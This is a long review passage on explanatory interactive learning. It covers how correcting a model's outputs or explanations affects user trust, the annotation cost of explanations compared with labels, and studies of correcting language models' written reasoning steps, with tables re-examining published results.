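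Trust and perceived accuracy may also have moved in different directions. Smith-Renner and colleagues report that people who suggested words trusted the weak model more than people who gave no feedback, but rated it as less accurate. The published responses don't fit the accuracy finding well, because 85% of those who suggested words agreed that the model could tell the two sports apart, compared with 80% of those who gave no feedback.

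### Expecting a model to correct itself

Many people expected the weak model to improve even if they had given it no feedback. On a new set of emails, 47% of this group expected it to do better, compared with 59% of those who had corrected labels and 76% of those who had suggested words. The researchers also showed people an email that the model had already misclassified and asked how the model would classify it now. Of those who had given no feedback, 53% expected the right answer.

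Seventeen of the 60 people in this group said that the model would learn from its mistakes. One wrote that "it would take what it did wrong, learn from it". Only 13% recognised that the model had nothing to learn from. But everyone had given the researchers the correct label for each email, so some may have assumed that the model would receive these labels.

Smith-Renner and colleagues suspected that explanations would encourage this belief, since people who can explain their mistakes often learn from them. They found no such effect. In the group that gave no feedback, 43% of those who saw explanations expected the model to get the misclassified email right, compared with 63% of those who didn't see them.

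Correcting a model could easily lead people to trust it too much. A clinic might report a fault, assume the model has learned from the report, and stop checking for the fault. Developers can reduce this risk by telling users when they last retrained the model and whether the fault is gone.

### Correcting boxes around faces

The clearest evidence that correcting a model lowers trust comes from Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*. They had 153 online workers review 90 photographs in three rounds of 30. The researchers had drawn boxes around the human faces by hand but presented them as the work of an AI system. In 18 photographs, a face had no box or a box was on something else.

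All participants said whether the system was right about each photograph. One group also corrected the system's mistakes by deleting boxes and drawing new ones. The researchers told this group that the system would learn from the corrections, and made them wait 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly updated. They told the other group only that its answers would go to researchers. The system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the three rounds for some participants, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest.

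Honeycutt and colleagues found that people who corrected a system gave lower trust ratings and lower estimates of its accuracy than people who didn't, whether the system improved, stayed the same or got worse. They had expected corrections to increase trust when the system improved, because experiments on human teams had found that people trust a decision-maker more if their input has an effect and less if it is ignored. Both groups noticed whether the system had become more or less accurate, so a failure to notice the changes doesn't explain the lower ratings.

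The researchers suggest that people remember mistakes more easily when they spend time on them. Fixing a wrong box takes several actions, while confirming a correct one takes only a moment. People may also have resented the extra work. The study can't separate these explanations from the effects of waiting or of believing that the system was learning, because only the people who made corrections did either.

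The effects were fairly small. Making corrections accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust and 3.5% of the variation in how far people's accuracy estimates were from the truth. The tests compared the two groups with each other, not with the system's real accuracy, so they show that correcting lowered people's opinions of the system but not that those opinions were too low.

### Three further experiments

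*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, by the same researchers, examined these explanations. The first experiment again used boxes around faces but fixed accuracy at 80%. Some of the 107 participants corrected the boxes, while the others only judged whether the boxes were right. Within each group, some people were told that the system was learning from their answers and others weren't.

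Telling people that the system was learning made no significant difference, so believing this probably doesn't explain the 2020 result. The test may have been weak, though, because people who were told this agreed only slightly that the system used their feedback correctly, averaging 4.71 on a seven-point scale.

The abstract says that giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy "regardless of whether the system accuracy improved". This fits only the 2020 study, because none of the three new experiments varied the system's accuracy. In the new face experiment, correcting the boxes had no significant effect on trust. Its effect on estimated accuracy narrowly missed significance, with a reported p-value of 0.050, though the paper's test statistic implies about 0.057. The only significant difference between people who corrected boxes and people who judged them was that those who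 corrected boxes answered more negatively when asked at the end how the system had changed, and this difference was barely significant.

The new experiment isn't fully independent of the 2020 study either, because two of its four groups, probably about 50 of the 107 participants, consist of people from that study. The new results are compatible with a small negative effect but add little evidence for one.

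The other two experiments used text. A naive Bayes classifier decided whether passages came from a history or a computer science textbook, and listed the five words that had influenced it most. The researchers gave it some obvious faults by reversing what it had learned about "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture", so that these words counted as evidence for history. One group only reviewed the output, a second corrected the labels, and a third corrected both the labels and the list of words. The researchers told the second and third groups that the classifier was learning from them, but it never changed, and it classified about 80% of the passages correctly in every round.

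The second experiment had 144 online workers, who all saw the passages in the same order. The third had 94 computer science students and varied the order. Neither found that feedback had a significant effect on trust, on estimated accuracy or on how relevant the words seemed. (The trust test in the third experiment has the degrees of freedom for 104 people, so it seems to include ten students whom the researchers had excluded for poor accuracy.)

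| Experiment | People | Effect of more detailed feedback on estimated accuracy | Effect on trust | Change in everyone's estimates when true accuracy stayed at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 2020 | 153 | Lower | Lower | – |
| Faces, 2026 | 107 | Not significant | Not significant | Fell |
| Text, online workers | 144 | Not significant | Not significant | Rose |
| Text, students | 94 | Not significant | Not significant | Rose |

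### Is subjectivity the reason?

The researchers think the results differed between faces and text because of the type of feedback. A face is either in the box or not, so fixing the box corrects an obvious error. People can reasonably disagree about the five most important words in a passage, so changing the list may feel more like teaching the system to think as they do.

The experiments don't test this directly. The 2026 face experiment and the text experiments all found no significant effect on trust or estimated accuracy, so the contrast on those measures depends on the 2020 study. The tasks also differed in ways other than subjectivity. The text classifier gave reasons for its answers, while a box around a face is part of the system's answer. The researchers acknowledge that this difference may have contributed to the contrast, and that they never varied subjectivity on its own.

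Smith-Renner and colleagues' results suggest that seeing a model's reasons may matter at least as much. Their participants also made subjective choices about words. With the strong model, participants who suggested words had much lower trust when they couldn't see the model's own words, but not when they could. Trust also didn't fall in the text experiments, where everyone saw the classifier's words.

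The changes over time are clearer than the effects of feedback. In both text experiments, people thought the classifier was getting better when it wasn't, even those who had given no feedback and had no reason to think it was learning. The students also found its explanations more relevant by the last round. The researchers suggest that people gradually came to accept the system's reasoning. That would be a serious problem for someone correcting explanations, who might stop objecting to a bad reason simply because she had grown used to it. With faces, estimates fell over time, perhaps because each mistake was easy to see.

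### Which error is more likely?

People seem to trust a model less when its mistakes are obvious and they have to fix them one by one. The evidence comes mainly from one experiment on face boxes, and a follow-up experiment reproduced only a small part of the result. It is less certain that these people trust the model too little, since dwelling on its mistakes might give them a more accurate opinion of it. Marking a colour patch as irrelevant may also lower trust, because it has a right answer, as fixing a face box does, but nobody has tested this.

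The experiments found no loss of trust when people adjusted reasons they could reasonably disagree about, such as which words in a text are important, as long as they could see the model's own reasons. Over-trust is the greater concern here, because people thought the model had improved when it hadn't. Giving feedback didn't cause that impression, since people who only reviewed the output had it too.

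People are also more likely to trust a model too much than too little when it is confidently wrong about cases that the program never selects. The argument for this is sound, but the evidence comes from simulations with planted faults.

These conclusions all concern what people say about a model. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) points out that a person's stated belief about an AI system can change without changing how much they rely on it. Furby and colleagues recorded how often people agreed with a model, but the model did not learn from people moving its concept sliders. To measure over-reliance and under-reliance after a lasting correction, researchers would need to let people correct a model's explanations, retrain it, and then count how often they accept its right and wrong predictions on new cases. As in a test of understanding, a comparison group should use the same retrained model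 without having corrected it.

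## What do explanations cost, and when do they repay it?

An annotator who marks a reason could have spent the same time labelling another example. If a label costs L and an explanation costs E, the money spent on one example with both would buy 1 + E/L examples with labels only. Explanations therefore repay their cost if a model trained on labels alone would need more than 1 + E/L times as many examples to become equally accurate. If marking a reason takes as long as choosing a label, for instance, the model trained on labels alone would have to need more than twice as many examples.

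The threshold is the same for a team that has already labelled its data. Explaining n labelled examples costs nE. The same budget would buy nE/L new labels, for a total of n(1 + E/L). This comparison doesn't apply if there are no more examples to label. A clinic studying a rare disease, for example, may have only the patients it has already seen.

### What annotators charge

In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) timed online workers on 200 sentences from film reviews. The workers either judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, highlighted the words that supported a label they had been given, or did both. Doing both took 263 seconds on average, slightly more than the 251 seconds for the two separate tasks combined. Choosing the label first apparently didn't make highlighting the supporting words faster.

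These times look too long. A label took 141 seconds, while Kulesza and colleagues' participants labelled a whole email about every ten seconds. Joshi and colleagues paid 25 cents for a label and report that all workers earned at least $16 an hour, but at that rate 25 cents pays for only 56 seconds. Either the recorded times include breaks or the workers earned less than the researchers intended. The discrepancy affects the threshold, because workers took 1.9 times as long to give both a label and an explanation as to give a label alone, but were paid only 1.4 times as much.

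Lee, Khanna and colleagues (2020) found in *LEAN-LIFE* that annotators took twice as long to give a label when they also explained it by highlighting helpful phrases or typing a reason. Zaidan and colleagues reported similar timings for film reviews. For images, Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, used Amazon's list prices of 1.2 cents for a label and 3.6 cents for a box around part of the image.

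| Source | Label | Explanation | Both | Saving needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues, time | 141 s | 110 s | 263 s | 1.9 times |
| Joshi and colleagues, pay | 25¢ | 30¢ | 35¢ | 1.4 times |
| LEAN-LIFE, time | – | – | Twice a label | 2 times |
| Tao and Shokri, price | 1.2¢ | 3.6¢ | 4.8¢ | 4 times |

### Why tasks differ so much

Long documents cost far more to annotate. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) assembled seven collections of text with human rationales and hired people to mark every piece of supporting evidence in some of the documents. The lengths below are in tokens, which are mostly words and punctuation marks. The lengths for film reviews and medical articles are averages for each whole collection.

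| Documents | Annotators | Length | Minutes per document | Tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Fluent English speakers | 774 | 5 | 155 |
| Medical articles | Medical professionals | 4,761 | 31 | 154 |
| Wikipedia texts | Online workers | 800–1,500 | 21 | 38–71 |

The medical professionals worked at almost the same speed as the people reading film reviews, but each article took six times as long as a review because it had six times as much text. Medical expertise also raised the hourly rate to $25, or about $13 an article, compared with $8.50 an hour, or about 71 cents a review, for the film annotators. The Wikipedia times came from the crowdsourcing site's records and may include breaks.

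These figures are high for rationales because the annotators had to find all the evidence. In the medical collection, ordinary rationales cover 1.3% of the text and exhaustive ones cover 4.5%. In the film reviews, they cover 9% and 19%. An annotator who needs only enough evidence to justify the label may not have to read the whole document.

The extra effort an explanation takes also depends on how much of the work the label already requires. To decide whether an article reports that a drug worked, an annotator has to find the relevant result, and highlighting it takes only a few more seconds. DeYoung and colleagues cite studies by McDonnell and colleagues in which giving a rationale added little effort when people judged whether documents were relevant. People can tell a fox from a cat at a glance, so drawing a box can easily take longer than choosing the label. Explanations therefore add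 relatively little effort where labels take a lot. If labels require no extra work, for example because a hospital's records already contain the diagnoses, E/L has no upper limit and explanations are hard to justify unless more labels wouldn't help.

### Is a three- to tenfold saving enough?

Tao and Shokri report that explanations reduce the number of training examples needed by a factor of at least three, and sometimes ten. They compare this reduction with the price of an explanation, which is three times that of a label, and conclude that buying both is more cost-efficient than collecting more labelled data. But this comparison omits the price of the label. An image with both costs 4.8 cents, compared with 1.2 cents for a label alone, so explanations save money only if they reduce the number of examples by more than a factor of four, and a threefold reduction loses money.

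One method uses a mask that marks the evidence for an image's label. It alternates between ordinary training on the labels and adjusting one added layer so that the network's internal features for the full image resemble its features for the marked region alone. The main test used simple drawings of foxes with triangular heads and cats with round heads.

The table shows an estimate of the break-even point based on their results. The third column gives the number of images that labels-only training would need to reach the same accuracy, estimated by linear interpolation between the sizes they tested.

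| Images with both | Accuracy | Images with labels only | Saving | Cost of both | Cost of labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75.0% | 480 | 9.6 times | $2.40 | $5.76 |
| 100 | 79.9% | 770 | 7.7 times | $4.80 | $9.24 |
| 300 | 84.8% | 1,125 | 3.8 times | $14.40 | $13.50 |
| 500 | 87.4% | 1,420 | 2.8 times | $24.00 | $17.04 |

Explanations were clearly worth their cost for 50 or 100 images, but by 300 images, labels alone were slightly cheaper. On a second set of drawings, which showed triangles pointing up or down, explanations cut costs about sixfold at 50 images and more than fivefold at 100.

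The baseline probably makes these savings look larger than they are. It was a small network trained on labels only, and its accuracy varied widely between runs. With 500 fox and cat images, the standard deviation was 15 percentage points, compared with about one point for the new method. This could mean that some baseline runs failed to train at all. Tao and Shokri tried nine combinations of learning rates for their own method but describe no such search for the baseline. If better settings prevented such failures, labels alone would reach the same accuracy with fewer images, and the break-even point would come earlier. Both sets of drawings are also artificial. The study included photographs of two similar bird species, but it tested too few training set sizes to calculate a saving.

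### Comparing models after equal annotation time

Joshi and colleagues compared labels and explanations by giving each the same annotation time. Every model started with 1,000 labelled sentences. The researchers used their timings to work out how many labels, explanations or pairs of both an annotator could add in a given time, and drew that many from an existing collection. In 48 hours, an annotator could add labels to 1,229 sentences, or both labels and explanations to 657.

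One of their tests used film reviews that people had rewritten slightly to reverse the meaning. The table shows the percentage of reviews for which a model classified both versions correctly, averaged over three runs. Without extra annotation, the score was 71.8%.

| Extra annotation time | Labels | Explanations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 68.7 | 72.2 | 65.2 |
| 5 hours | 71.6 | 72.4 | 74.5 |
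| 24 hours | 71.6 | 73.4 | 70.7 |
| 48 hours | 77.1 | 73.4 | 78.7 |

Joshi and colleagues conclude that explanations are the better choice when annotation time is short, and that labels, with or without explanations, are better when there is plenty. They report that, on average across tests on unfamiliar kinds of review, 30 minutes of explanations worked about as well as 24 hours of labelling. But labels only began to help noticeably after about 24 hours, and in the table both scores are within half a point of the score with no extra annotation. The standard deviations reach 17 points, so most of the differences could be chance.

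The result for large budgets has a different problem. Annotators could explain only the 1,000 starting sentences, which would have taken about 31 hours at 110 seconds each. The scores for explanations at 24 and 48 hours are identical, so the experiment can't show whether more explanations would have kept helping. The fairest comparison in the table is between labels alone and labels with explanations at 48 hours. The two models did about equally well, although the one with explanations received only about half as many new sentences. Time spent on explanations therefore helped close to as much as the same time spent on labels.

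LEAN-LIFE also held annotation time equal, and the models with explanations scored more than 5 to 10 points higher in F1 than the baselines while using half as many labelled examples. Much of the advantage may come from unlabelled text, which the baseline models had no access to. If an annotator explains a label by writing that the phrase "caused by" occurs between two names, a program can find similar sentences and label them automatically. One explanation can therefore produce many labels, much as the plant biologist's single rule covered 2,410 leaf images. But models can also learn from unlabelled text without explanations, for instance by training on their own most confident predictions. A baseline that did so would show how much the explanations themselves added.

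A fair comparison would therefore give both sides the same total budget, including the cost of the labels, and the same starting examples, unlabelled data, network and amount of tuning. The result can also depend on the test data. In Joshi and colleagues' main experiments, explanations made no significant difference on reviews like those in the training set, but they raised accuracy from 89.8% to 95.5% on longer film reviews from another collection.

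### Explaining only some examples

The estimates so far assume that somebody explains every example, which is often unnecessary. In Friedrich and colleagues' benchmark, RRR needed masks for only a few dozen of 60,000 images. Joshi and colleagues found that explaining 5% of their training sentences could work as well as explaining all of them. At the speed they measured, that reduces the work from about 210 hours to 11. The result depended on which sentences they chose. Accuracy on the longer film reviews was 96.5% with the best rule, which picked sentences where the model's map had no strong highlights. It was 92.4% with a random 5% of sentences and 86.2% with a random 15%, which is lower than the model without explanations. Adding explanations shouldn't reduce accuracy, so these results probably contain a lot of noise.

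Tao and Shokri tried explaining only the rarer class. In one experiment, foxes made up 50 of 500 training images. The table shows accuracy on test images with the animals' bodies removed, leaving only the heads.

| What the team buys | Cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 500 labels | $6.00 | 73.1% |
| 500 labels and 50 explanations | $7.80 | 79.0% |
| 500 labels and 500 explanations | $24.00 | 81.1% |

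Fifty explanations produced about three-quarters of the gain for a tenth of the extra money. Reaching 79.0% with labels alone would have taken roughly 790 images, or $9.48. But with 1,000 images, explaining the rarer class no longer improved accuracy.

Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, used boxes on only 1% of the training images, which was 25 images for PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs. Training rewarded the network for placing more of its positive attribution inside the boxes. The share inside rose by up to 23 percentage points, while F1 for naming the objects fell by 0.3 points. In general, they found a trade-off between attribution placement and classification performance when the test photographs resembled the training photographs.

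They did improve accuracy on a version of Waterbirds, a collection of bird pictures, in which every training image of a waterbird has a water background and every landbird a land background. Boxes on 1% of the training images raised accuracy for waterbirds on land from 43.4% to 56.1%, and overall accuracy from 68.7% to 71.2%. The boxes also don't need to be precise. Making them up to 50% larger on the everyday photographs had almost no effect with this objective, although it did harm with another objective that rewards the network for filling the whole box.

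Another way to reduce the cost is to ask for feedback only when the model needs it. *Interactive Learning from Explanations with Adaptive Guidance* (Moazen, Lavoie-Cardinal and Durand, 2026) has an expert point out where the model's explanation is irrelevant during training. In tests, this matched or exceeded methods that had the full correct evidence from the start, with fewer interactions. The expert was simulated, so the tests don't measure the cost of keeping a dermatologist available while a network trains. *Learning from Exemplary Explanations* (Hagos, 2023) goes further and proposes giving the model just two images and their GradCAM maps as examples to learn from, because detailed feedback is expensive in fields such as medical imaging.

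### Yes-or-no answers and automatic marks

A person can look at an attribution map and say whether it is right, without drawing anything. Lee, Payani and Chau (2024), in *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations*, collected these judgments from 5,893 online workers for three image collections. For Waterbirds, workers said whether the strong highlight was mainly on the bird. Two workers judged each map, and the researchers ignored maps on which the two disagreed. They then trained the network to keep the maps that both workers had accepted and to move its attribution away from the regions highlighted in the maps that both had rejected.

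This version of Waterbirds has a few exceptions in its training data, such as 56 waterbirds on land. The table shows accuracy on the worst group of birds.

| Feedback | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None, original network | 28.4% |
| Exact outlines, RRR | 54.0% |
| Exact outlines, best of three other methods | 64.6% |
| Boxes | 66.4% |
| Yes or no, all 4,795 images | 72.3% |
| Yes or no, 500 images | 69.7% |

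The simplest feedback gave the best result, although boxes were slightly better when averaged over all the groups (85.9% compared with 85.2%). It needed only 1,000 answers for 500 images. (The paper's text swaps the worst-group and average figures for the smaller set, since it gives the worst group as more accurate than the average.) The study didn't time the answers or compare their price with that of boxes, but one click should be quicker than drawing a box.

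The accepted maps helped more than the rejected ones. Training on the "yes" answers alone reached 67.4%, compared with 46.6% for the "no" answers alone. In Teso and Kersting's scheme, a person does nothing when a prediction is right for the right reasons, which would discard the more valuable answers. But relying on accepted maps means that the network must produce some good ones to begin with. If it used the background in every image, people would have nothing to accept.

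Programs can also make the marks. Joshi and colleagues used two existing lists of emotional words to highlight the reasons in film reviews automatically. With their main method, accuracy on the longer reviews was 95.8%, compared with 95.5% for human marks. But on tests of specific skills, such as handling changed names, most of the models that used the word lists failed more often than the model without explanations. For images, a program can use a written description of the object to find the relevant region. Rao and colleagues cite earlier work that guided networks with language, and they consider a small number of coarse boxes similarly effective. Automatic marking saves time, but somebody still has to know what the right evidence is and check that the program has found it.

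### Costs outside annotation

The price per mark leaves out the work of finding good annotators. Joshi and colleagues paid 50 cents per item for a qualifying task that selected 250 workers, so they spent at least $125 on it. Labeling their timed sentences, with three workers per sentence, cost about $150. They also removed careless answers by hand. These prices don't include the extra mental workload that some people reported when they saw explanations.

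Someone also has to build an interface. LEAN-LIFE's interface accepts typed reasons, but a program has to translate each one into a rule, so as the annotator types, the interface suggests phrases the program can parse. Lee, Payani and Chau ran a pilot study just to decide how to display the maps. Colouring the important region red hid parts of the picture, so for two of the three collections they showed the original image and two kinds of highlighting side by side.

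Tuning can take more work than making the marks. The best weight for the accepted maps in Lee, Payani and Chau's method ranged from 5,000 on one collection to 50 million on another, so a team with new data would have to search again. Rao and colleagues trained each version with three different penalty weights and chose among the results partly by how well the maps matched boxes on a separate set of validation images. A team that copied this procedure would need those boxes as well as the original 25.

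The extra computation varies widely between methods. Lee, Payani and Chau's method took under five minutes for the Waterbirds dataset on a single graphics processor. When they tried RES, an older method, it hadn't finished even one of its 2,205 training steps after three hours. Rao and colleagues found that penalising the explanation at a middle layer made training 1.7 times faster than penalising it at the input pixels, and improved the explanation maps about as much.

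A team can reuse some of this work for several models. Lee, Payani and Chau reused the answers about their first network's maps to correct a newer kind of network, ConvNeXt, whose worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 66.2% to 76.7%.

### When something else is a better purchase

Once a team has a few hundred examples, adding more labels is usually better than adding explanations if labels are cheap and the training data contain no strong shortcut. In Tao and Shokri's drawings, the advantage of explanations shrank steadily as the training set grew. Labels also improve accuracy on ordinary cases, which explanations often fail to do.

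When training images contain a strong shortcut, more labels of the same kind may not improve accuracy. Tao and Shokri added a small square to every training image, in one corner for foxes and another for cats, and tested the networks on images without it. With labels only, accuracy was 62.0% after training on 50 images and 60.1% after training on 1,000. With explanations, it was about 73% in both cases. At that rate, no number of labels would have reached the same accuracy, so a break-even calculation would favour explanations at almost any price.

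But marking reasons should be compared with collecting examples in which the shortcut fails, such as foxes with the cats' square, rather than with collecting more of the same data. In the two-feature model, a single such example was enough to fix the weights. Tao and Shokri themselves suggest that, when people already know the shortcut, removing it from the data and training on the clean images is simpler and more effective than penalising the model for using it. A program could remove a coloured patch beside a mole without anybody drawing a box on each image. Marking reasons is more useful when nobody can collect examples in which the shortcut fails or edit the shortcut out, or when people discover the shortcut only by looking at the model's explanations.

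A team should also try methods that need no extra annotation. On Waterbirds, one that adjusts the network's outputs with the help of a second network reached 61.7% accuracy on the worst group, so the yes-or-no answers should get credit for only the last 11 points of their 44-point gain. Changing the network may help even more. Before any correction, ConvNeXt reached 66.2%, compared with 28.4% for the original network, and did about as well as the original network after correction with boxes. But changing the network doesn't reliably help. On photographs of faces in which hair colour predicted smiling, ConvNeXt's worst-group accuracy was 26.8%, compared with 32.6% for the original network, which yes-or-no answers raised to 83.3%.

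## Does this work with language models?

A language model can give its reasons in words, often by writing out a series of steps before it answers. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. Suppose a runner does three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out his weekly distance. If it writes "3 × 60 = 160" and answers 480 metres, a reader can change 160 to 180 and let the model continue from there to 540. The reader can say exactly what is wrong, which someone marking the map of the red sports car couldn't do.

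Editing a language model's written reasoning can also take effect at once. An explainer produces an attribution map after the prediction, so editing the map does nothing until somebody retrains the model. A language model produces its answer from the question and the text so far, including any step a person has edited, but it may not use that step. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines reasoning as faithful if the question influences the answer through the written steps, and unfaithful if the question influences the answer directly.

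If a model doesn't use its written steps to reach its answer, a reader may find nothing in them to correct. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites an experiment in which reordering the options in multiple-choice questions lowered models' accuracy by up to 36%, although their written reasoning never mentioned the order. The same problem arises when an attribution map omits the colour patch.

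### Does the answer depend on the written steps?

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took chains of thought that had led to right answers and altered one step, for instance by changing a number. They deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, the altered step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. In 94.5% of cases, the model reached the right answer without mentioning the error. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of harder reasoning tasks, the altered step led to a wrong answer in 40.9% of cases. Jia and Mu attribute most of the difference to how hard the task is for the model.

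These experiments add errors to sound reasoning, whereas a user corrects faulty reasoning. Still, users mostly have reason to correct a model on problems that are hard for it, where its answer seems to depend more on the written reasoning. That should make corrections more effective, but also make the model more likely to follow a mistaken one.

In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) used puzzles that required a model to follow a chain of two to six invented facts. They replaced one written step with a different fact and worked out in advance what the new answer should be. Qwen3-4B gave that answer in 88.2% of cases. When they left the text alone and instead replaced the model's internal activations at that step, the figure was 76.9%. They consider the lower figure a better measure of whether the model relied on the step. The 88.2% matters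 more to a user who only wants a better reply, though real problems are less tidy than these puzzles.

The effect of a correction also depends on where in the model's reasoning it is made. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio et al., 2026) found that models typically settle on an answer well before their reasoning ends, and that the remaining steps leave the answer's probability unchanged. Correcting one of those later steps may therefore not change the answer.

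It is hard to tell from the text which steps in a model's reasoning matter. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) had models restart from each step 50 times and counted how often they reached the same answer. In one geometry solution, two sentences expressed almost the same doubt about an earlier error. The first made no difference, while the second raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Language models that judged the steps from the text alone missed many of the important ones.

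People also did badly on a similar task. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, asked 80 people which of four earlier sentences would change a later sentence if it were deleted. They chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. These results imply that a reader can't easily tell whether fixing an error will matter, even if she can find the error itself, as when she checks that 3 × 60 isn't 160 without knowing how the model used the result.

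### Correcting a single reply

A corrected step can change one reply or the trained model. If the system only regenerates the reply, the model doesn't change and may repeat the mistake for the next user. Furby and colleagues' concept sliders had the same limit. If developers train the model on the correction, its answers to other questions can change too, as in the Revise step of XIL.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Interaction*, compared two ways for a user to repair a model's reply, describing the error in conversation or editing the reasoning directly. The model solved 54.15% of 20,000 difficult science and mathematics problems unaided. One round of correction raised this to 65.18% with conversation and 74.89% with editing, so conversation repaired about 24% of the failures and editing about 45%.

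In most of these tests the "user" was a program that had the reference solutions. Students who corrected the model on 200 of the hardest problems solved 172 within four rounds, compared with 150 for the program. Editing wasn't the only difference between the two methods. Zhou and colleagues' system also highlights the edit, removes most of the text after it, hides some of the numbers and has another model rewrite the result as a new prompt. They acknowledge that the method depends on the user finding the error, and that the model may follow a wrong correction.

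*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) tested whether ordinary people find such errors in the output of Llama3.3-70B. The study kept 80 of 122 recruits after excluding those who failed attention checks or repeatedly copied text from the screen. Each person saw answers to four GSM8K problems, two right and two wrong. People who thought an answer was wrong wrote feedback on the step they thought was faulty. The system then kept the steps before it and regenerated the rest.

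One group saw an ordinary chain of thought, while the other saw a structured version in which each step included its goal, premises and result, with links to the earlier steps it depended on.

| Measure | Structured steps | Ordinary chain |
|---|---|---|
| People | 37 | 43 |
| Answers judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| People who recognised at least one wrong answer | 13 | 24 |
| Feedback led to a right answer, among those people | 36% | 60% |

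Guessing would have given 50% correct judgements. Schröppel gives no separate detection rate for wrong answers, but its range can be calculated from the other figures. The structured group made 148 judgements, of which about 92 were correct. Only 74 judgements were about right answers, so even if all of those were correct, people must have caught at least 18 of the 74 wrong answers. Only 13 people caught any, and each saw two, so the group caught at most 26. The detection rate was therefore between 24% and 35%. The same calculation gives 36% to 56% for the ordinary chain.

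Even on the most favourable reading, feedback repaired about 13% of the wrong answers in the structured group and a third in the other. Neither the difference in judgement nor the difference in repairs was statistically significant. People rated the structured version as significantly more useful and easier to use, although it didn't measurably help them. The structured replies were about three times as long, which Schröppel suggests may have cancelled out their benefits.

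The experiment also has no group that only asked the model to try again, so some of the repairs may have come from the second attempt rather than from what people wrote.

### Training on the passages people marked

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) used feedback to change the model itself, Llama-3.1-8B. Annotators read a question, a source document and two of the model's responses. They highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons such as "it's too wordy" or "it states something that's factually wrong", and chose the better response.

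The program then prompted the same model to fix the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right. Three marked passages produced four versions of the response, including the original. Each pair of consecutive versions became a training example, and training raised the probability of the later version relative to the earlier one.

People supplied the highlights and reasons, marking 1,303 passages they disliked in 277 responses. A larger model wrote the questions, and Llama wrote all the responses and revisions. The main baseline was standard preference training, which learns only from which of two whole responses a person preferred. Four people judged head-to-head comparisons on 40 new prompts. The table gives the results as Elo scores, which are ratings calculated from wins and losses.

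| Training pairs | Elo score |
|---|---|
| None, original model | 1383 |
| Preferred and rejected responses | 1465 |
| Original and first revision | 1525 |
| Original and final revision | 1612 |
| Every pair of neighbouring versions | 1634 |

A lead of 169 points over the baseline means people should prefer the new model's response about 73% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for that lead is wide, from 4 to 247 points. Training on every intermediate version wasn't significantly better than training on just the original and final ones.

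Annotators spent 455 seconds on a pair of responses when they marked passages, only 9% more than the 419 seconds they spent when they just chose the better response. They had to read both responses carefully in either case.

The experiment didn't include a model trained on revisions that Llama made without human marks, or with random ones. CH-Wang and colleagues say they haven't yet tried replacing the human feedback with a model's. Without these comparisons, it's unclear how much of the gain comes from people's judgement and how much from having the model revise its own work. The annotators also criticised the response rather than the reasoning that led to it, so their marks are more like Zaidan and colleagues' rationales than corrections of a model's explanation.

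Researchers have trained language models on corrected reasoning steps without having people make the corrections. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) describes an editor that finds where a model's reasoning first breaks an instruction and changes as few words as possible. The editor is a program, another model or a combination of the two. As in XIL, the corrections focus on mistakes the current model makes.

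### Editing a model's description of what someone wants

In *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026), people corrected a model's conclusions about their own preferences. The trained model is small, is fitted separately to each person, and predicts which of two options that person will choose. The language models involved don't change.

A language model lists reasons for choosing one option over another and condenses them into ten dimensions, such as "privacy" for moral dilemmas or "emotional depth" for films. Ten weights, θ, represent the person's preferences, one for each dimension. If u is the difference between two options on those dimensions, the predicted probability that the person picks the first option is σ(θ · u), where σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1.

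Each person made 20 choices. After each one, people in the feedback groups saw three statements about what the choice suggested they liked or disliked. One group could confirm or remove each statement, and another could move it to any of five levels, which for films ran from "skip" to "love". Training minimised

prediction error + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

where θ̄ is a set of weights calculated from the person's feedback. The last term resembles an explanation penalty, because it grows as the model's weights move away from what she said.

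The baseline used the same ten dimensions but learned only from the choices. Each feedback group had about 150 people. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on choices left out of training. It also shows how strongly people preferred the description of their tastes that used their feedback, where zero means no preference.

| Choices | Feedback | Change in accuracy | Preference for the new description |
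|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | Confirm or remove | +4.5 | +0.47 |
| Moral dilemmas | Five levels | +2.3 | +0.64 |
| Films | Confirm or remove | −0.7 | +1.07 |
| Films | Five levels | +2.6 | +1.37 |

Real people made all the choices and corrections, so this is the closest of these studies to a complete XIL loop. Accuracy rose by a statistically significant amount in three of the four cases. In the fourth, where people confirmed or removed statements about films, accuracy didn't rise, but people clearly preferred the new description. Approval from the person who made the corrections is therefore weak evidence that the corrections improved the model.

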